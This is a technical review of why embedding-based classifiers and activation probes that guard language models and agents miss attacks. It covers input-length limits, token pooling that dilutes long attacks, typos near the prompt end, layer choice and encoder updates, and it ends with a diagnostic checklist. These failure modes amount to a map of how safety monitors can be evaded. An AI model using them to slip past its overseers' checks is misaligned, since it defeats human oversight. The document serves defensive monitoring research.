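T3's strongest result against disguised attacks comes from a test on 46 prompts made with HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 apparently missed only two of them. But HILL is designed to get an answer from a language model, and nobody had adjusted these prompts to lower their T3 scores, so the result does not test how well T3 catches attacks designed to evade it.

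## Failures that come from a classifier's architecture

An alarm based on embedding distance can detect only evidence that the embedding preserves. To produce that embedding, a text classifier usually cuts the text to a maximum length, splits it into tokens, computes an embedding for each token at some layer, and pools these into one. Each step can remove the signs of an attack. New training examples go through the same steps, so they can lose the same signs.

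### Input limits and tokens

PIGuard and CodeBERT read at most 512 tokens. If an attack begins after that point, the classifier produces the same embedding with or without it. The two representations overlap completely, so distance cannot reveal the attack. Training on such documents could lead the classifier to flag harmless openings. An independent encoder can reveal the attack only if it reads further into the document. Splitting the document into passages and scoring each one avoids the limit but creates more chances for a false alarm.

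A tokeniser divides text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, typically whole common words and fragments of rarer ones. A misspelling can turn one familiar token into several fragments. A classifier that counts whole words doesn't register the misspelled word, so the text's embedding moves towards those of texts without it. The embedding may be no farther from the training data, since many harmless texts also lack the word. Training on misspelled attacks would help only with the spellings included, unless the classifier uses smaller pieces, such as short runs of letters. A neural network can often infer the intended word from context, which makes the effect of a misspelling harder to predict.

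### How averaging hides an attack

If ten tokens of an attack each carry a signal of 1 and all other tokens carry 0, the average is 0.1 in a 100-token input and 0.001 in a 10,000-token input. The pooled embedding approaches that of harmless text at the same rate. If a is the average embedding of the attack tokens and h that of the harmless ones, an input of n tokens has the pooled embedding

h + (10/n)(a − h)

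Its distance from h is therefore 10/n times the distance between a and h.

A lower threshold for long inputs would not fully compensate. Suppose each token's signal also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. The average over n independent tokens then has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which shrinks more slowly than the signal does.

| Input length | Average signal | Random variation | Signal ÷ variation |
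|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

If the training positives are short, a long document containing a known attack lies far from all of them, so the failure can look like a coverage gap. Measuring the distance to the training negatives corrects this impression, because the document lies close to them. A more direct check is to embed short passages of the document separately and take the smallest distance between any passage and any training positive. If one passage lies very close to a known attack, pooling lost the evidence.

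Keeping the highest token score instead of the average preserves the signal at any length, but a longer harmless text is more likely to contain a high-scoring token. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the false-positive rate is 1% for 1,000 tokens, 9.5% for 10,000 and nearly 100% for 900,000.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues faced this trade-off in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and set the thresholds without long inputs too. They then tested the probes on harmful requests combined with large amounts of program code, and on harmless coding requests extended in a similar way to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They compared several ways of pooling:

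- A plain average of the token scores.
- Attention, a weighted average in which training determines which tokens get the most weight.
- The highest token score. The probe does this with several sets of learned weights and adds up the results.
- The highest window, which computes an attention-weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the largest.

Attention reduces dilution without removing it. If v is a token's score and u its learned relevance, the pooled score is

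[exp(u₁)v₁ + … + exp(uₙ)vₙ] / [exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₙ)]

Suppose each of ten attack tokens receives 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they receive 91% of the total weight in a 1,000-token input, but only 1% in a million-token input.

The table shows the results for long inputs. The last column is a combined score from nine tests on long and short inputs, with false alarms on ordinary requests weighted ten times as heavily as misses.

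| Pooling | Trained on long inputs | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless inputs | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | No | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Highest token | No | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest window | No | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |

In these results, the attention design raised no false alarms on long inputs, but it missed most of the attacks. The highest-token design, which Kramár and colleagues introduce to fix attention's false alarms on such inputs, did raise them, and a larger version of it flagged 82.1% of the long harmless inputs. Since the thresholds were set on shorter inputs, the error rates on long ones reflect badly placed thresholds as well as lost evidence.

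Either a better design or better training data was enough to fix most of the long-input failure. For the probes trained without long inputs, the published miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks, of which the attention probe missed 203 and the window design missed 7. Training the attention probe on long inputs lowered its miss rate to the equivalent of about three attacks, slightly better than the window design. But this training took 22 times the resources, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training hardware's memory and the system has to keep loading them in parts.

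Attention's failure was therefore at least partly due to a gap in training coverage. Training on long examples can increase the weight of attack tokens until they outweigh a million others. A plain average of linear scores can't be adjusted this way, because raising the scores of the attack tokens also magnifies the random variation in the rest. The plain average's 99.1% miss rate looks more like an architectural weakness, but Kramár and colleagues did not test this by training that design on long inputs.

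Other tests fit their conclusion that a probe needs varied training data as well as a suitable design. The window design still missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks and no rewritten attacks, so more varied data might help. The evidence that varied data are necessary is weaker than the evidence about design, because the main comparison does not vary the mix of short training examples.

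Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. On twelve public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, attention and the highest-token version had almost the same median AUROC (0.975 and 0.969).

### Typing errors and the position of a probe

Many probes avoid pooling by reading only a message's last token, whose embedding draws on everything before it. This keeps averaging from diluting the evidence, but it makes the probe depend heavily on the text near the end. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested how much ordinary typing errors disturb such probes.

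In measurements on three language models, a single typo rotated the internal embedding of the affected token by 43° to 56° on average. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, apparently because the models recovered the meaning from context. The measurements covered only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, not misspellings that split a word into fragments.

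They then trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, and added an average of 3.3 small typing errors to each test prompt, mostly near the end. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even after they reset the threshold for the altered prompts. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. In a separate check, a language model judged that the tested models had interpreted the versions with and without errors as the same request in 94.6% of cases.

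The table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, for errors near the end of the prompt and for a heavier test with errors throughout it.

| What the probe reads | Errors near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Last 16 tokens, averaged | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, small neural network, averaged | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
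| All tokens, highest score | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over all tokens helps when there are only a few errors, because it dilutes them just as it dilutes a short attack. It fails when errors are spread throughout the text, whereas attention and taking the highest score can still rely on the undamaged tokens. Using a more powerful classifier on the last token did not help. A small neural network lost 12.5 points there, about as much as the linear probe.

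David and colleagues also tried two repairs that kept the linear probe. Retraining it on prompts with typing errors raised recall on the altered prompts to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss. In the second repair, they appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to every prompt, retrained the probe to read the end of that text, and discarded the text before the model replied. This raised recall on the altered prompts to 98.7%, 0.6 points below recall on clean prompts, and recovered 95% of the loss without any misspelled training examples. The two recoveries add up to well over 100%, so either change can prevent many of the same misses, and the loss can't be divided into one part due to the data and another due to the design.

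Distance would probably reveal few of these misses. A typo ten tokens before the end rotated the last token's embedding by 4.7°, while the angle between different prompts was 34.6°, so the altered prompt should remain close to its clean version. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a summary of the same research, claims that a typo can change a prompt's representation more than switching to an unrelated prompt does. But it compares the 43° to 56° measured at the typo with the 34.6° measured at the end of the prompt. Changes right at the end have larger effects on the last embedding. The most disruptive punctuation change in the study rotated it by 26.4°, which an alarm might detect. David and colleagues did not compare the distances of caught and missed prompts.

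Unfamiliar datasets caused a much larger loss than typing errors. When the researchers left one dataset at a time out of training, recall on clean prompts averaged 38.9% across the seven datasets that contained both classes. Moving the reading position raised this average to 47.2%, but most of the loss remained.

### Reading several layers

A probe that reads one layer can miss information that is clearer in another. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared single-layer and multi-layer probes on nine language models and seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts. All the probes read the last token of the prompt and used the same training data.

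Their own method locates each prompt relative to the two classes at every layer, using the distances to the class means, the distances to the nearest neighbours in each class, and the score of a linear classifier. It reduces these values to 39 numbers, such as the most unsafe value at any layer, and a final classifier combines them. The table shows the average AUROC over the nine models.

| Probe | AUROC |
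|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.933 |
| Best single layer | 0.941 |
| All layers, scores based on class means | 0.911 |
| All layers, linear classifier at each layer | 0.954 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 |

Reading more layers did not help by itself, since the version based on class means did worse than one good layer. With a linear classifier at each layer, combining the scores worked as well as Geometry-Lite. Geometry-Lite's gain over the best single layer looks small in AUROC but was larger at a strict threshold, with recall 7.9 percentage points higher at a 3% false-positive rate. On the three hardest benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.883, against 0.868 for the best single layer, a difference no larger than the reported variation.

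Switching from the last layer to the best one raised AUROC from 0.935 to 0.950 on Gemma 2 9B but made no difference on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Distances could show where the evidence for a particular missed attack is lost. If the attack lies near the training positives at a middle layer but among the negatives at the last, the choice of layer is a likely cause of the miss. Sim and Park do not report this comparison for individual misses.

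They did find that the best way to read a layer can change on unfamiliar data. The linear classifiers separated the classes more sharply on benchmarks represented in training, while the class means held up better on the hardest benchmarks when those were left out of training. In Fomin's held-out tests, however, distance to class means did worse than an ordinary probe, so neither method is reliably better on new data.

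### Noise added to a toxicity classifier's embeddings

A classifier that takes a language model's embeddings as input also depends on that model staying the same. If a developer updates the model, a text similar to the training data can get an embedding unlike those the classifier was trained on. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) that a very small change is enough to break such a classifier.

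In one experiment, researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of a small Qwen model, then added noise to the test embeddings to imitate a model update. With noise of magnitude 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 80%, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed the failure.

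The change was probably much larger than the reported rotation of about 1°. The paper's main formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates of an embedding of length 1. The noise then has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which rotates the embedding by about 31°.

Even noise of this size does not fully explain the collapse. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that a typical score has a size of 1 and that the noise changes it with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Normally distributed noise would push such a score across zero only about 5% of the time. They also report a collapse when they moved every embedding in the same direction. Before rescaling, this shift adds the same amount to every score and cannot change their order, so AUROC should have stayed nearly constant. The reported collapse is therefore weak evidence about how much change a classifier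 can tolerate, and the researchers acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

### Real changes to the encoder

Real model updates damage probes less uniformly. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four tasks on two language models and tested them, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The rate of large drops also depended on the task. It was 57.1% for probes that detect personal information and 7.9% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

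The updated models still encoded most of the evidence, but differently. Probes retrained on those models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same texts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new embeddings back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Representation overlap cannot have been the main cause of the failures, because no such map could separate texts that the new model had given the same embedding.

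The distance embeddings move is a poor predictor of how much a classifier's performance drops. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes trained on four base models to reasoning models made by fine-tuning those base models on another model's written reasoning (distillation). Individual prompts' embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with those from the base models, or rotations of about 16° to 38°. This range includes the simulated noise of 31°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

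A linear probe's ranking of texts changes only if they move by different amounts along the one direction it uses. Random noise does this, but a real update may move many texts together. Tsatsos also found that the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35° in distilled and instruction-tuned models, but the size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy. These probes may have been unusually stable because Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, the benchmark Duan used for the most stable of the four tasks.

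A classifier can fail at its deployed threshold even when its AUROC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept the probe and its threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. When an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A later Mistral update lowered the scores instead, cutting recall from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their 18 main tests.

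If an update moves scores without changing their order, a developer needs a new threshold rather than more attacks. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine tests from the first group of updates. They also compared ways of detecting damaging changes without new labels, counting a change as damaging if the false-positive rate doubled or halved. A general test for a shift in the scores of harmless prompts raised an alarm for nearly half of the changes that weren't damaging. Estimating the false-positive rate at the deployed threshold caught 92% of the damaging changes and raised false alarms for 10% of the others. The shift test reacts to any movement of the scores, even when no harmless prompts cross the threshold and the false-positive rate stays the same.

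## Telling a coverage gap from an architectural weakness

A long document can be far from short training positives in embedding space, and the classifier can also lose the attack in it during pooling. If most distant attacks are long, the miss rate will rise with distance even if distance doesn't cause the misses. A developer has to change the training data and the design separately to find out which repair will work.

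### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 2,000 attacks, half short and half long. An attack counts as near if it lies within a chosen distance of at least one positive training example, and far otherwise.

| Attacks | Near | Near, missed | Far | Far, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Long | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 480 (60%) |
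| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

The filter misses 10% of short attacks and 60% of long ones, at either distance. It misses more far attacks than near ones overall (50% versus 20%) only because most far attacks are long, so this difference isn't good evidence of a coverage gap. Ranking the attacks as near or far would still separate misses from catches with an AUROC of 0.66, better than the 0.593 that distance achieved on CodeBERT's errors.

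Comparing attacks of equal length exposes the mistake but does not rule out a coverage gap. The filter may miss long attacks because pooling dilutes them, or because the training set contained hardly any. If the training set is the cause, more long attacks in the data would help, and the chosen distance was a poor measure of what was missing.

### Splitting a rise in errors into three parts

A developer can also match old and new inputs on their whole embedding instead of on one property such as length. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the old data or the new. Inputs that it cannot place in either source form a shared group. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, each old input gets a weight of g and each new input a weight of 1 − g, where g is the estimated probability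 that the input is new. Inputs that clearly belong to one source therefore get weights near zero.

Let E be the classifier's error rate. The rise in errors splits exactly:

E(new) − E(old) = [E(old, shared) − E(old)] + [E(new, shared) − E(old, shared)] + [E(new) − E(new, shared)]

Suppose the error rate is 5% on old inputs and 45% on new ones. In the shared group, it is 8% for old inputs and 12% for new ones. Of the 40-point rise, 3 points come from a larger share of familiar but difficult inputs, 4 from inputs that look alike but now have different outcomes, and 33 from inputs that are rare or absent in the old data. If the cause is a coverage gap, the third part should be large. If the second part is large, that suggests the embedding omits something that the correct label depends on.

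Cai and colleagues tried this on census data with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained it on data from West Virginia that left out education, and its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland. The middle term accounted for much of the drop. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% without any training examples from Maryland. In another test, the training data contained nobody over 25, and the last term dominated. Adding people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but underrepresented, reweighting the existing examples was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

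Similar drops in accuracy therefore needed different repairs, which were a new feature, new examples or new weights. The researchers created these shifts themselves and tried the repair that each split suggested. A stricter test would also try the repairs that each split suggested would not help.

When a developer applies the method to a filter, the old and new data must both contain attacks and harmless inputs, and the proportion of attacks must be the same in each. If the developer includes only attacks and uses the embedding from which the filter computes its score, the middle term is always zero, because attacks with the same embedding get the same verdict.

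An experiment on satellite images shows why making inputs look familiar may not help. Cai and colleagues examined a training method that makes the embeddings of old and new images hard to tell apart. The method reduced the errors attributed to unfamiliar embeddings but increased those in the middle term, and the classifier did no better on new images than one trained normally.

### Crossing data with architecture

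The most direct test is to train four versions of the classifier, one for each combination of old or new training data and old or new architecture. The new data includes added examples of the kind of attack the classifier missed. The table shows two invented sets of results, measured as recall on that kind of attack.

| Training data | Architecture | Recall, mostly a coverage gap | Recall, both changes needed |
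|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40% | 40% |
| New | Old | 80% | 42% |
| Old | New | 45% | 41% |
| New | New | 90% | 88% |

The interaction is the part of the joint improvement that the two separate improvements do not account for:

interaction = both − data only − architecture only + neither

For the coverage gap, the interaction is 90 − 80 − 45 + 40 = 5 percentage points. New data alone raise recall by 40 points and the new architecture alone raises it by 5, so the developer should collect data first. In the other case, the interaction is 88 − 42 − 41 + 40 = 45 points. A developer who tried one change at a time would see gains of 2 points and 1 point and might abandon both. This could happen if a filter processes only the start of a document and has never trained on attacks near the end. Adding those attacks to the training data doesn't help while the filter cannot process them, and a longer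 input limit may help little until the filter has trained on them.

The interaction can also be negative. With recalls of 40%, 85%, 84% and 90%, it is −39 points, because either change alone removes most of the misses. The Gemini probes behaved somewhat like this on long inputs, where either suitable training data or better pooling was enough. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so a negative interaction may partly reflect limited room for improvement.

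If a new architecture prevents most of the failures, training data matter little in preventing them. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) studies models that choose among several candidates and sometimes change their answer when the candidates appear in a different order. Preventing the candidates from influencing one another reduced these changes from 8.30% to 3.82% of test cases. Some changes remained because the model still had access to each candidate's position. The full design kept the rate at 0.04% even when the researchers removed examples with reordered candidates from training, though those examples still affected the quality of answers on unfamiliar data.

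### Making the four results comparable

The test attacks must be separate from those added to the training set, or an increase in recall may only show that the classifier has memorised them. Removing exact copies is not enough if the remaining test attacks share a template or author with the added ones. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) notes that training on attacks works best against the kinds of attack used in training. A developer should therefore test on new attacks of the kind the classifier missed, taken from a source that contributed nothing to the training set, and report results for other kinds separately.

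The added examples should match the missed attacks in form as well as wording. Liu found that when attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught those that were in its training data as short prompts no more often than those that were not. The added examples should also include harmless inputs of the same form, so that the classifier does not learn to treat the form itself as a sign of an attack.

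Adding examples changes both the amount of training and its content. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), a study of small language models that learn addition, separates these effects with a control group that received the same amount of extra data, consisting of duplicates of familiar content. A similar control for a filter is a version trained on an equal number of extra examples of familiar attacks. If this control improves as much as the filter trained on the new kind of attack, the gain does not come from filling a coverage gap.

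Replacing the architecture can also unintentionally change the training data. A newer pretrained model has usually learned from different text, so its advantage may come from that text rather than the architecture. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) avoids part of this problem in a study of vision-based driving. It trains three architectures on the same data and schedule, then repeats the comparison with different training data. For a text filter, the closest equivalent is to keep the pretrained model and change only one part of the design, such as the pooling rule or the input limit.

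Each of the four classifiers needs its own threshold, chosen to give the same false-positive rate on the same kind of harmless inputs.

The experiment also needs repeated training runs. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) trained three image architectures on three datasets, with 50 runs of each combination. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points. If σ is that standard deviation and each version has n independent runs, the standard error of the interaction is

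2σ / √n

With σ = 0.69 and a single run of each version, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.4 points. Recall on unfamiliar attacks can vary far more. Over ten runs, the web-attack detector of Kisielewicz and colleagues forwarded between 50% and 81% of unseen path traversal requests, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much variation, ten runs of each version would leave a standard error of 6.3 points. That is too large to distinguish an interaction of 5 points from zero, but small enough to establish one of 45 points.

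### When missing data harm one design more than another

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a real case in which the effect of missing data depended on the detector's design. The detectors check an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken it over. Some use the names of the tools, while others use only general behaviour, such as the number of calls and the variety of tools. The training data came from AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs.

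Tool coverage here is the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appears in the harmless training runs. Hiding the names of a random share of the known tools during testing varied coverage without changing the runs. The ranking of the detectors changed at around 50% coverage and reversed below it. One detector, a neural network that takes the sequence of tools as input, represents every unknown tool by the same token. That token never appeared in training, so the network had learned nothing about how to use it.

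Abbasi and colleagues removed this network's reversal without adding new attacks or changing the architecture. During training, they replaced each tool name with the unknown-tool token 20% of the time. A similar change reduced a simpler detector's reversal to a near tie. The design had created an input that never appeared in the training data, so it would be misleading to attribute the failure to data or architecture alone.

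Retraining can seem more effective than it is when the training and test data come from the same source. No detector trained on AgentDrift ranked runs from a second benchmark, AgentDojo, better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52). One of these designs reached 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested it within AgentDojo. But the retrained detector may only have learned a dataset shortcut, because fixed attack strings and other surface features separate the classes in that benchmark, so the higher score doesn't establish that new data closed a coverage gap.

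AlignmentCheck, a language model prompted to judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's goal, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. It differs from the other detectors in size, design and pretraining, so this result cannot show which difference explains its success.

### Different training with the same architecture

An early malware study, *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018), compared classifiers that differed only in the attacks used to train them. Each Windows program was represented by 22,761 entries recording which system functions it uses. An attacker could add functions but not remove any, as in the earlier study of Flash files. The researchers tried to measure how many of each classifier's blind spots training had explored.

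A program that already uses s of the m functions has 2^(m−s) possible versions, including the original. They define coverage as the average share of these versions that appears in training. The exact calculation required too much computing power, so they instead divided the number of distinct malicious samples seen during training by the number of originals. A ratio of 1 means training added no new samples.

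The experiment used six classifiers with the same architecture. Five were each trained on attacks generated by a different method. The table gives the average share of malicious files that got past each classifier, excluding attacks generated by the method used to train it.

| Method used to generate training attacks | Coverage ratio | False-positive rate | Average evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
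| None | 1.0 | 8.2% | 88% |
| Gradient steps, fixed rounding | 2.6 | 9.6% | 39% |
| Gradient steps, random rounding | 4.0 | 11.8% | 14% |
| Several functions at a time | 3.5 | 8.2% | 34% |
| One function at a time | 1.0 | 9.1% | 97% |
| An earlier method | 1.6 | 4.3% | 48% |

Al-Dujaili and colleagues mention a correlation between coverage and evasion but do not calculate it. For the six pairs in the table, it is about −0.92. Differences in false-positive rates explain some of the variation, since the most robust classifier also flagged more harmless programs than any other, but they cannot explain all of it. The classifier trained on attacks that add several functions at a time had the same false-positive rate as the one trained without attacks, yet only 34% of attacks of the four other kinds got past it, compared with 85% for the classifier trained without attacks.

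Testing a classifier only on familiar attacks can make it look more robust than it is. The classifier trained on attacks that add one function at a time missed only 7.9% of such attacks, but at least 91.8% of every other kind.

The coverage ratio measures how many training samples there are, but not where they lie. Even at a ratio of 4, the samples cover almost none of the possibilities, because a program that uses 100 functions has 2^22,661 versions. The robust classifiers must therefore have generalised from a tiny sample rather than seen examples from every blind spot. The experiment shows that training affected evasion within one architecture, but it cannot show whether another architecture would have needed those training examples.

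*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares how well two language models detect malicious scripts written in PowerShell, a language for automating tasks on Windows. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general model, and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct has the same architecture and tokeniser but had further training on cybersecurity text. Fetterman took malicious scripts that had been classified correctly and rewrote them in ways intended to preserve their behaviour. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts, and Llama missed none.

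The same architecture with different learned weights avoided these misses, so the architecture alone did not make them inevitable. There is also some evidence that Foundation-Sec retained the relevant information. In the missed scripts that Fetterman examined, its internal activations still contained a signal of maliciousness, but later processing reversed the signal's effect. Representation overlap is therefore unlikely at the point in the model where the signal was present.

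The experiment does not establish a coverage gap either, because Fetterman did not add rewritten scripts to Foundation-Sec's training and test it again. The extra security training may have caused the misses by making the model depend too heavily on particular words. If so, training it on more scripts of the usual kind could cause more misses.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cybersecurity text, because the two models differ in their instruction training too, and Fetterman did not set their thresholds to the same false-positive rate. On 74 pairs of ordinary scripts, Foundation-Sec made no errors and Llama made about seven, mostly on harmless scripts. Llama's scores for malicious scripts were also further above its threshold (by 8.15 on average, against 3.75 for Foundation-Sec), so a rewrite had to lower the score more to change its verdict. Some of the difference may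 therefore come from Llama flagging scripts more readily.

The sample was small too, and four groups of four rewritten scripts account for 16 of the 19 misses. The wording of the instructions also affected the results, even with the same training data and architecture. When Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose, the model caught one group it had previously missed, but its misses on another set of 43 scripts rose from 5 to 12.

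### A ceiling on sets of rules

A monitor with fixed rules offers a simple way to separate the limits of a design from poorly matched training data. In *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, Zhang (2026) studied eight rules for detecting hijacked agents. Each rule flags a specified action if it follows one of several triggering actions within a few steps. A program derived the rules from 847 attack runs on GPT-4o mini. Unlike a trained classifier, the monitor has no learned weights, but its rules still depend on example attacks.

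Let p₁ be the share of attacks that follow the most common pattern, p₂ the share that follow the next most common, and so on. Zhang's limit for a monitor with n rules is

recall ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the three most common attack patterns account for 30%, 20% and 10% of attacks, two rules can catch at most 50% and three at most 60%. This limit follows directly from the proof's assumptions that each attack follows only one pattern and each rule detects only one. A rule that detected several patterns could exceed the limit, so the limit depends on how finely a researcher divides attacks into patterns.

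Subtracting the ceiling from 100% gives the misses that better example attacks could not remove unless the rules were also broader or more numerous. The difference between the ceiling and actual recall has other causes. The table applies this to three of the eight language models Zhang tested.

| Model controlling the agent | Ceiling | Recall | Missed because of the ceiling | Other misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
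| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 31% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 6% | 73% | 21% |

The 28% loss for GPT-4o mini cannot come from mismatched attacks, because the rules came from attacks on that model. Zhang attributes losses of about this size to two rules that had to be switched off because they raised too many false alarms. If the same problem accounts for 28 points of the loss on Llama, the mismatch between attacks on the two models could account for the remaining 25 or so. New example attacks might recover those 25 points, but catching the 16% above the ceiling would require changing the rule set.

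The published figures only partly support this account. When Zhang derived new rules from attacks on Gemini, recall did not improve. Zhang takes this to confirm the ceiling, but recall was 6% and the ceiling would have allowed 27%, so something else must have prevented the improvement.

The ceilings are also doubtful. Zhang counted patterns only among attacks that the monitor had missed, but the proof concerns all attacks. For Gemini, the seven largest clusters of missed attacks add up to 40%, more than the supposed ceiling for eight rules. Contrary to Zhang's argument, a high entropy, meaning that attacks are spread over many patterns, does not force a low ceiling. Eight equally common patterns have an entropy of 3 bits, slightly above the 2.81 reported for Gemini, and eight rules could cover all of them.

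### Diagnosing a set of misses

A developer can often find the cause without running the whole two-by-two experiment. The checks below start with those that take the least effort and end with retraining. Different groups of misses may have different causes, so each group needs its own diagnosis.

1. Check that the misses are real attacks. Have someone relabel a sample without seeing the classifier's verdict and, where it is safe, test whether the attacks work. Biswas found that the attacks two production detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught, so those misses could not be dismissed as weak attacks.

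2. Check the threshold on current harmless inputs. If the misses still score above nearly all harmless inputs, a new threshold may be enough. If many harmless inputs score higher than the misses, continue.

3. Check what the classifier receives. Look for attacks beyond the input limit, damaged text and recent changes to the model that computes the embedding. Score the passage containing the attack on its own. If the classifier catches the passage but misses the full document, suspect the input limit, the pooling rule or a lack of long training examples.

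4. Group the misses by attack type, source, length and form. Within each group, compare them with attacks that the classifier caught, using held-out inputs for both. Measure distances to training positives and training negatives separately, and repeat the measurement with an independent encoder. If misses are farther from the positives than similar catches are, a coverage gap becomes more likely but is not yet established.

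5. Test whether the existing embedding separates the classes. Keep it fixed and train a small classifier on labelled attacks and harmless inputs of the missed kind, then test it on examples from another source. If it works, the embedding contains the necessary information, and retraining the final classifier may suffice. If it fails, try another layer, pooling rule or encoder. A failure with a linear classifier alone does not prove overlap, because a more flexible classifier might succeed.

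6. Add a modest number of examples of the missed kind, both malicious and harmless, and retrain without changing the architecture. Compare the result with a control that received the same amount of familiar data. If recall rises on separate attacks of that kind and the control does not improve, the evidence favours a coverage gap. Adding examples in several batches shows whether recall is still rising or has levelled off.

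7. If many misses remain, change the part of the design that the earlier checks implicated. Train it on both the old and the new data to complete the two-by-two experiment, with repeated runs and equal false-positive rates. A large gain on the old data points to an architectural weakness, while a gain that appears only with the new data means that both changes are needed.

8. Test the repaired classifier on older attacks, other kinds of attack and ordinary traffic, in case the repair has moved the errors elsewhere. If the original misses were evasions, let an attacker search for new ones against the repaired version, as Maiorca and colleagues did with their retrained Flash detectors.
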